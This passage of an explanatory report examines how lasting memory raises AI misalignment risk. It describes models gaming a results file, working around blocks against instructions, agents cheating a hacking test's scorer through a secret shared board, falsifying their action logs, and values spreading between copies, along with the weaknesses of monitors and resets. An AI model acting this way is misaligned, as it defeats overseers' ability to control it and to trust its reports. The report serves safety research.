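Anthropic used this on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused for ethical reasons and didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its vectors included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected awareness of being tested more than 5 per cent of the time, while the written reasoning usually showed almost none.

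A description can be wrong in some details and still allow a good reconstruction. Redwood Research also warns that if developers trained a model to reason through such descriptions, the words could become an arbitrary code for the vectors while still looking like English.

Another Anthropic method, the J-lens, looks for the pattern of activity linked to each word the model might say now or later. Inc. Russia reports that when researchers replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, the model's answers about the capital, language, currency and continent all changed, so the patterns do influence the answers. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 edited a results file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to. The J-lens showed "manipulation" while the model edited the file and "realistic" while it picked plausible numbers.

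These patterns make up less than 10 per cent of the activity that Anthropic measured. With them switched off, the model still wrote fluently but could barely solve multi-step problems, so the readable part seems to matter a lot for reasoning. But a method that looks for words could easily miss something that has no word, such as a half-formed suspicion about a batch of samples.

Researchers tested the J-lens and the autoencoders on models that learned from human text and still wrote out their reasoning. Vectors that a model learns to pass to itself may be harder to read. The best evidence so far comes from DiffusionGemma, a Google model that carries internal vectors forward as it repeatedly revises a text. Google DeepMind researchers say they can often work out what those vectors encode. Redwood Research welcomes the work but doubts it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expects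 it to become less effective as models grow.

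## What lasting memory adds to the danger

Overseers who can't fully read a model's memory have most to fear if the model could use it for something they would want to stop. Cotra's claim that memory makes Alex dangerous as well as useful probably rests on an argument like this:

1. Some harmful projects, such as gaining lasting control of a company's computers, take far more steps than an agent can fit into one session.
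2. At every stage, the agent needs to know the aim, which steps are finished and what comes next.
3. It can get this information only from a record that outlasts the session, or by working it out again from what it can see.
4. In a long, secret project, working it out again is too unreliable, because much of what matters isn't visible, such as which lie the agent told to whom.
5. An agent with a harmful aim therefore needs lasting memory to carry out such a project.
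6. Developers who want AI to do months of research will give it lasting memory.

These steps don't give the agent a harmful aim, which in Cotra's story comes from training that sometimes rewards deceit by mistake. OpenAI has since found a milder version of this problem in its own training, which sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

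Memory can still affect how an agent pursues an aim, because patience is useful only if the agent will still know later what it was waiting for. If Magma caught Alex trying to seize control and punished it with a large negative reward, Cotra expects Alex would become "more patient and calculating".

The first step also limits the argument. An agent can do serious damage in an afternoon, and it needs no lasting memory for that.

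### Reaching the same aim without memory

A model might not need a record of its aim to pursue it across sessions. Every session starts from the same weights, so a model that decides to mislead its overseers in one session may well decide the same in the next.

This objection is strong if the model is consistent. Suppose a plan requires the model to pursue the same aim in 20 consecutive sessions. If the model arrives at that aim in 99 per cent of sessions, independently each time, the probability that it does so in all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If it does so in only 1 per cent of sessions, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. With lasting memory, the model could leave a note in one of those rare sessions, and in the other 19 it would only have to read the note and go along with it.

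Memory therefore adds the most danger when a model rarely has bad aims. A model that has bad aims in every session is dangerous even without memory, and ordinary tests are more likely to expose it.

An agent that keeps no memory between sessions would find its progress harder to reconstruct than its aim. It could infer some progress from its surroundings. A half-written program shows what remains to be done, and the agents that ran a simulated shop for a year relied on stock levels and a bank balance. But an agent with something to hide would try to leave few traces, so its later sessions would have little evidence of what earlier ones had done.

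### Drift during long runs

Tests before release are mostly run on a model with little or no history. The model's behaviour may drift as it accumulates experience, within one long run or over many sessions, and the test results then no longer apply to the system people are using.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited internal use, it did things that pre-release tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

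In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past a restriction that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a block. OpenAI noted that each step of such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result.

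An hour of work can fit into one context window, so the GitHub case doesn't depend on lasting memory. The model was persistent in the everyday sense that it kept trying. The conflicting instructions may be enough to explain its behavior, so the case also doesn't show that its aims changed with experience.

OpenAI reports a problem closer to drift, in which its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember kept them aligned for longer, though the company gives no figures. Better memory can therefore also make agents safer, because an agent that remembers its task but forgets a restriction is more dangerous than one that remembers both.

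The controlled experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Hägele and colleagues found more mistakes and less consistency in long runs, but they don't show an agent acquiring a new goal. A random mistake normally has no lasting effect, but if the agent records it as the accepted way of doing something, it may repeat the mistake in later sessions.

### Spread between copies

A shared memory can carry a disposition from one copy of a model to others. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* calls this memetic spread, which it defines as long-term memory making an initially rare disposition more common or more potent.

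In the post's example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it responds with only a trivial, short-sighted gesture. Occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies care more about the issue. Over many rounds, the concern could grow strong enough to motivate copies to seize power over the company, for example by secretly tampering with the training data for future models.

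Redwood Research thinks some values would spread better than others. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, whereas one that cares only about its current task has none. Memory could therefore favour the more dangerous dispositions even if nobody designed it to.

Such notes spread if each one leads, on average, to more than one similar note in the next round of sessions. If the average is 1.5, one note has about 985 successors in the seventeenth round, though growth slows once few unaffected sessions remain. If the average is only 0.8, the chain dies out. Nobody knows the real figure, which would depend on how often copies read each other's notes and how easily the notes persuade them.

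Such a disposition could easily escape notice before release. If it appears in one session in 1,000, a test of 500 sessions has a 61 per cent chance of missing it. Larger tests help, but Redwood Research points out that although testers can fill a memory with as much material as the system will have in use, they may not be able to reproduce the long chain of events that determines which memories survive.

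The post calls the risk speculative and acknowledges that there were no clear examples of it. It also notes that copies can influence each other through a common codebase, chat messages or repeated training on recent work, so the shared memory need not be a special database.

### The message board of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face involved agents building a shared memory that nobody had given them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

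The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared storage service.

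Projects on this message board lasted longer than the agents that started them. The board's founder handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. The newcomer became a major coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. A project to learn how the automatic scorer worked began on 9 July but soon stalled. The coordinator read the early reports and restarted the project with other agents, and on 11 July one of them obtained part of the answer.

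Some agents also seem to have copied their notes to the board in case a restart wiped their recent memory. Others agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, because the board would preserve the results, which would otherwise have been lost.

This is good evidence for the second and third steps of the argument. A shared record let agents continue work they hadn't started and whose history they hadn't seen. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even very long-lived single agents probably wouldn't have, although they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

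Participation in the attack also spread quickly after an agent reported a breakthrough on 11 July, rising from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent of the agents on the board. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join. But the board's users were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, and they had already chosen to look for help there. Nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison.

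The spread of a tactic is also different from the spread of a value. Of 100 agents that joined around the peak, an AI classifier classified 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. Most could already have wanted to cheat before they read any messages. OpenAI traced the behaviour to more than two months before the attack and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

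The agents don't seem to have had a long-term plan against people either. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A record also can't continue a project by itself. Early on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at once, including the leading coordinators of the attack. Their messages stayed on the board, but activity fell sharply. The record could still influence newcomers, since a later group of agents found the board again after 13 July and adopted one of its conventions.

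In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models as the company built them, and those models could conceal and expand it. She accepts that the July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or play a long game, but thinks they easily could have done so if they had wanted to fool human investigators.

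Cotra's scenario would need a memory that survives from one generation of models to the next. The July board carried projects between agents for a few days, within a single company's tests. Her estimate is based mostly on how fast the agents' scale, cooperation and ambition had grown, and that trend has very few data points.

### False memories

Anyone who misleads an agent in one session normally affects only that session. With lasting memory, an outsider who succeeds once in planting a false entry can mislead every later session that retrieves it. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a day and 2 per cent of them retrieve the entry, it affects 20 sessions a day, or 600 in a month, until someone finds and deletes it.

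The July message board gives some idea of how a false record affects agents, though the agents made its errors themselves. They read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI ran no such check, and that the agents could have got full marks with a cheat they had found within hours. Instead, most of the agents' activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into making cheats look legitimate. The newcomer that became a coordinator picked up the mistake from the founder's handover notes.

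Other agents could have read the same paper and made the same mistake, so this case doesn't isolate the damage from a false memory. In a simpler case, one agent wrongly predicted when the agents' computers would restart and persuaded others to hurry their plans.

The agents also couldn't reliably tell who had written a message. On 13 July one of them apologised for accidentally posting under another's name and setting off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. Agents could use the signatures to confirm that two messages came from the same author, but not that the author was right or well-intentioned. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

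### Limits on memory and what they cost

The most obvious safeguard is to empty the memory regularly. In the simple model of spreading notes, a reset every five rounds would limit any chain to about eight notes per round. It would also erase any useful lessons the copies had recorded. An operator could check the lessons and keep the good ones, but that would take extra work.

Emptying Alex's database between episodes stops it from carrying notes to another project, but Alex could still carry out a long plan within a single six-month episode. More frequent resets would interrupt any such plot, but they would also interrupt the research.

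Emptying one store may not be enough either. On 6 July, two days before the main message board appeared, OpenAI replaced the shared storage, which erased an earlier board. Agents began new runs on 7 July and were leaving each other messages again within about 20 hours. According to OpenAI, these agents had been trained while the earlier board existed, so the habit may have remained in their weights after the messages were gone. If so, removing it would also have required going back to an older version of the model. It's also possible that the agents rediscovered the idea. Two agents on the new board seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, which supports the objection that copies can arrive at the same idea without a shared record.

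Shorter training episodes would affect the model's aims, and Cotra's footnote on Cold Takes links them to less power-seeking. A model that gets no reward after an eight-hour episode ends presumably has less reason to plan for next week.

A good researcher plans for next week, but if the score covers only today's work, training won't reward Alex for keeping clear notes for tomorrow. If Magma adds tomorrow's results to today's score, it restores the long horizon it was trying to avoid. Audits also lengthen the horizon. Cotra expects that if Magma goes back and changes the rewards for bad behaviour, Alex will learn to care about its score after all the corrections, which may come long after the episode.

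The July agents' behavior also casts some doubt on how well a short horizon would hold. Several risked or ended their own runs for results that only others would see. This may reflect training to cooperate, and some believed they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their chances. Others were more self-interested. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew its version minutes before it finished because it judged the risk to its score too high.

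Giving each group of copies its own memory would limit how far a bad note can spread. If 1,200 agents used 12 stores, with 100 agents to each, a note could directly reach at most 99 others. But the copies would no longer pool what they learned, which Patel considered one of the main advantages of AI workers. The separation must also cover everything the agents can write to. OpenAI meant most of its agents to be isolated, but they made contact through a service meant to supply software.

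Once information is public, it can spread beyond any store that held it. OpenAI quickly closed the results that its model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited them. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a rival company, also read the post and used its ideas in its own entry. The content was harmless, but OpenAI could not have made everyone forget it.

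A readable store lets an operator see what agents are passing on. Dated versions would also let the operator find when an entry changed and restore the earlier version. However, text may work less well than vectors, and Redwood Research warns that a model could hide a message in innocent-looking words.

Reading the whole record is also a large job. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly on AI agents that read the record for them. Those agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and in one case they played down plainly deceptive behaviour.

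The store also has to be out of the agents' reach. Agents falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases the researchers found were all small tests and easy to spot. They saw no sign that agents had successfully altered old entries, but couldn't rule it out.

To protect the monitor from bad memories, Redwood Research suggests using a fresh copy of the model, without access to the shared memory, to watch the working copies. The fresh copy would cost extra to run and might not understand what it saw. OpenAI found that a monitor needs to follow a long run from start to finish, because no single action reveals the problem. A fresh monitor could read the full history of one run, but the analysis agents tended to side with what they read, which suggests that the history might influence the monitor too.

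OpenAI tested such a monitor by replaying a small number of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the safeguards from failures it already knew about, and a few weeks is short compared with the projects such models are meant for.

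Retesting deals with drift most directly, provided the tests include the memory the system has built up. Redwood Research notes that this takes substantial resources and that the testing team may already be busy with the next model. Testing once a week would take fewer resources than testing after every update, but a harmful change could go unnoticed for days.

Redwood Research still thinks that repeated audits, a monitor without memory and help from the model itself could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. The model's help is most useful early, before a bad disposition has spread widely enough to make that help unreliable.

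All of this depends on how people respond to a warning. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents using the storage service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
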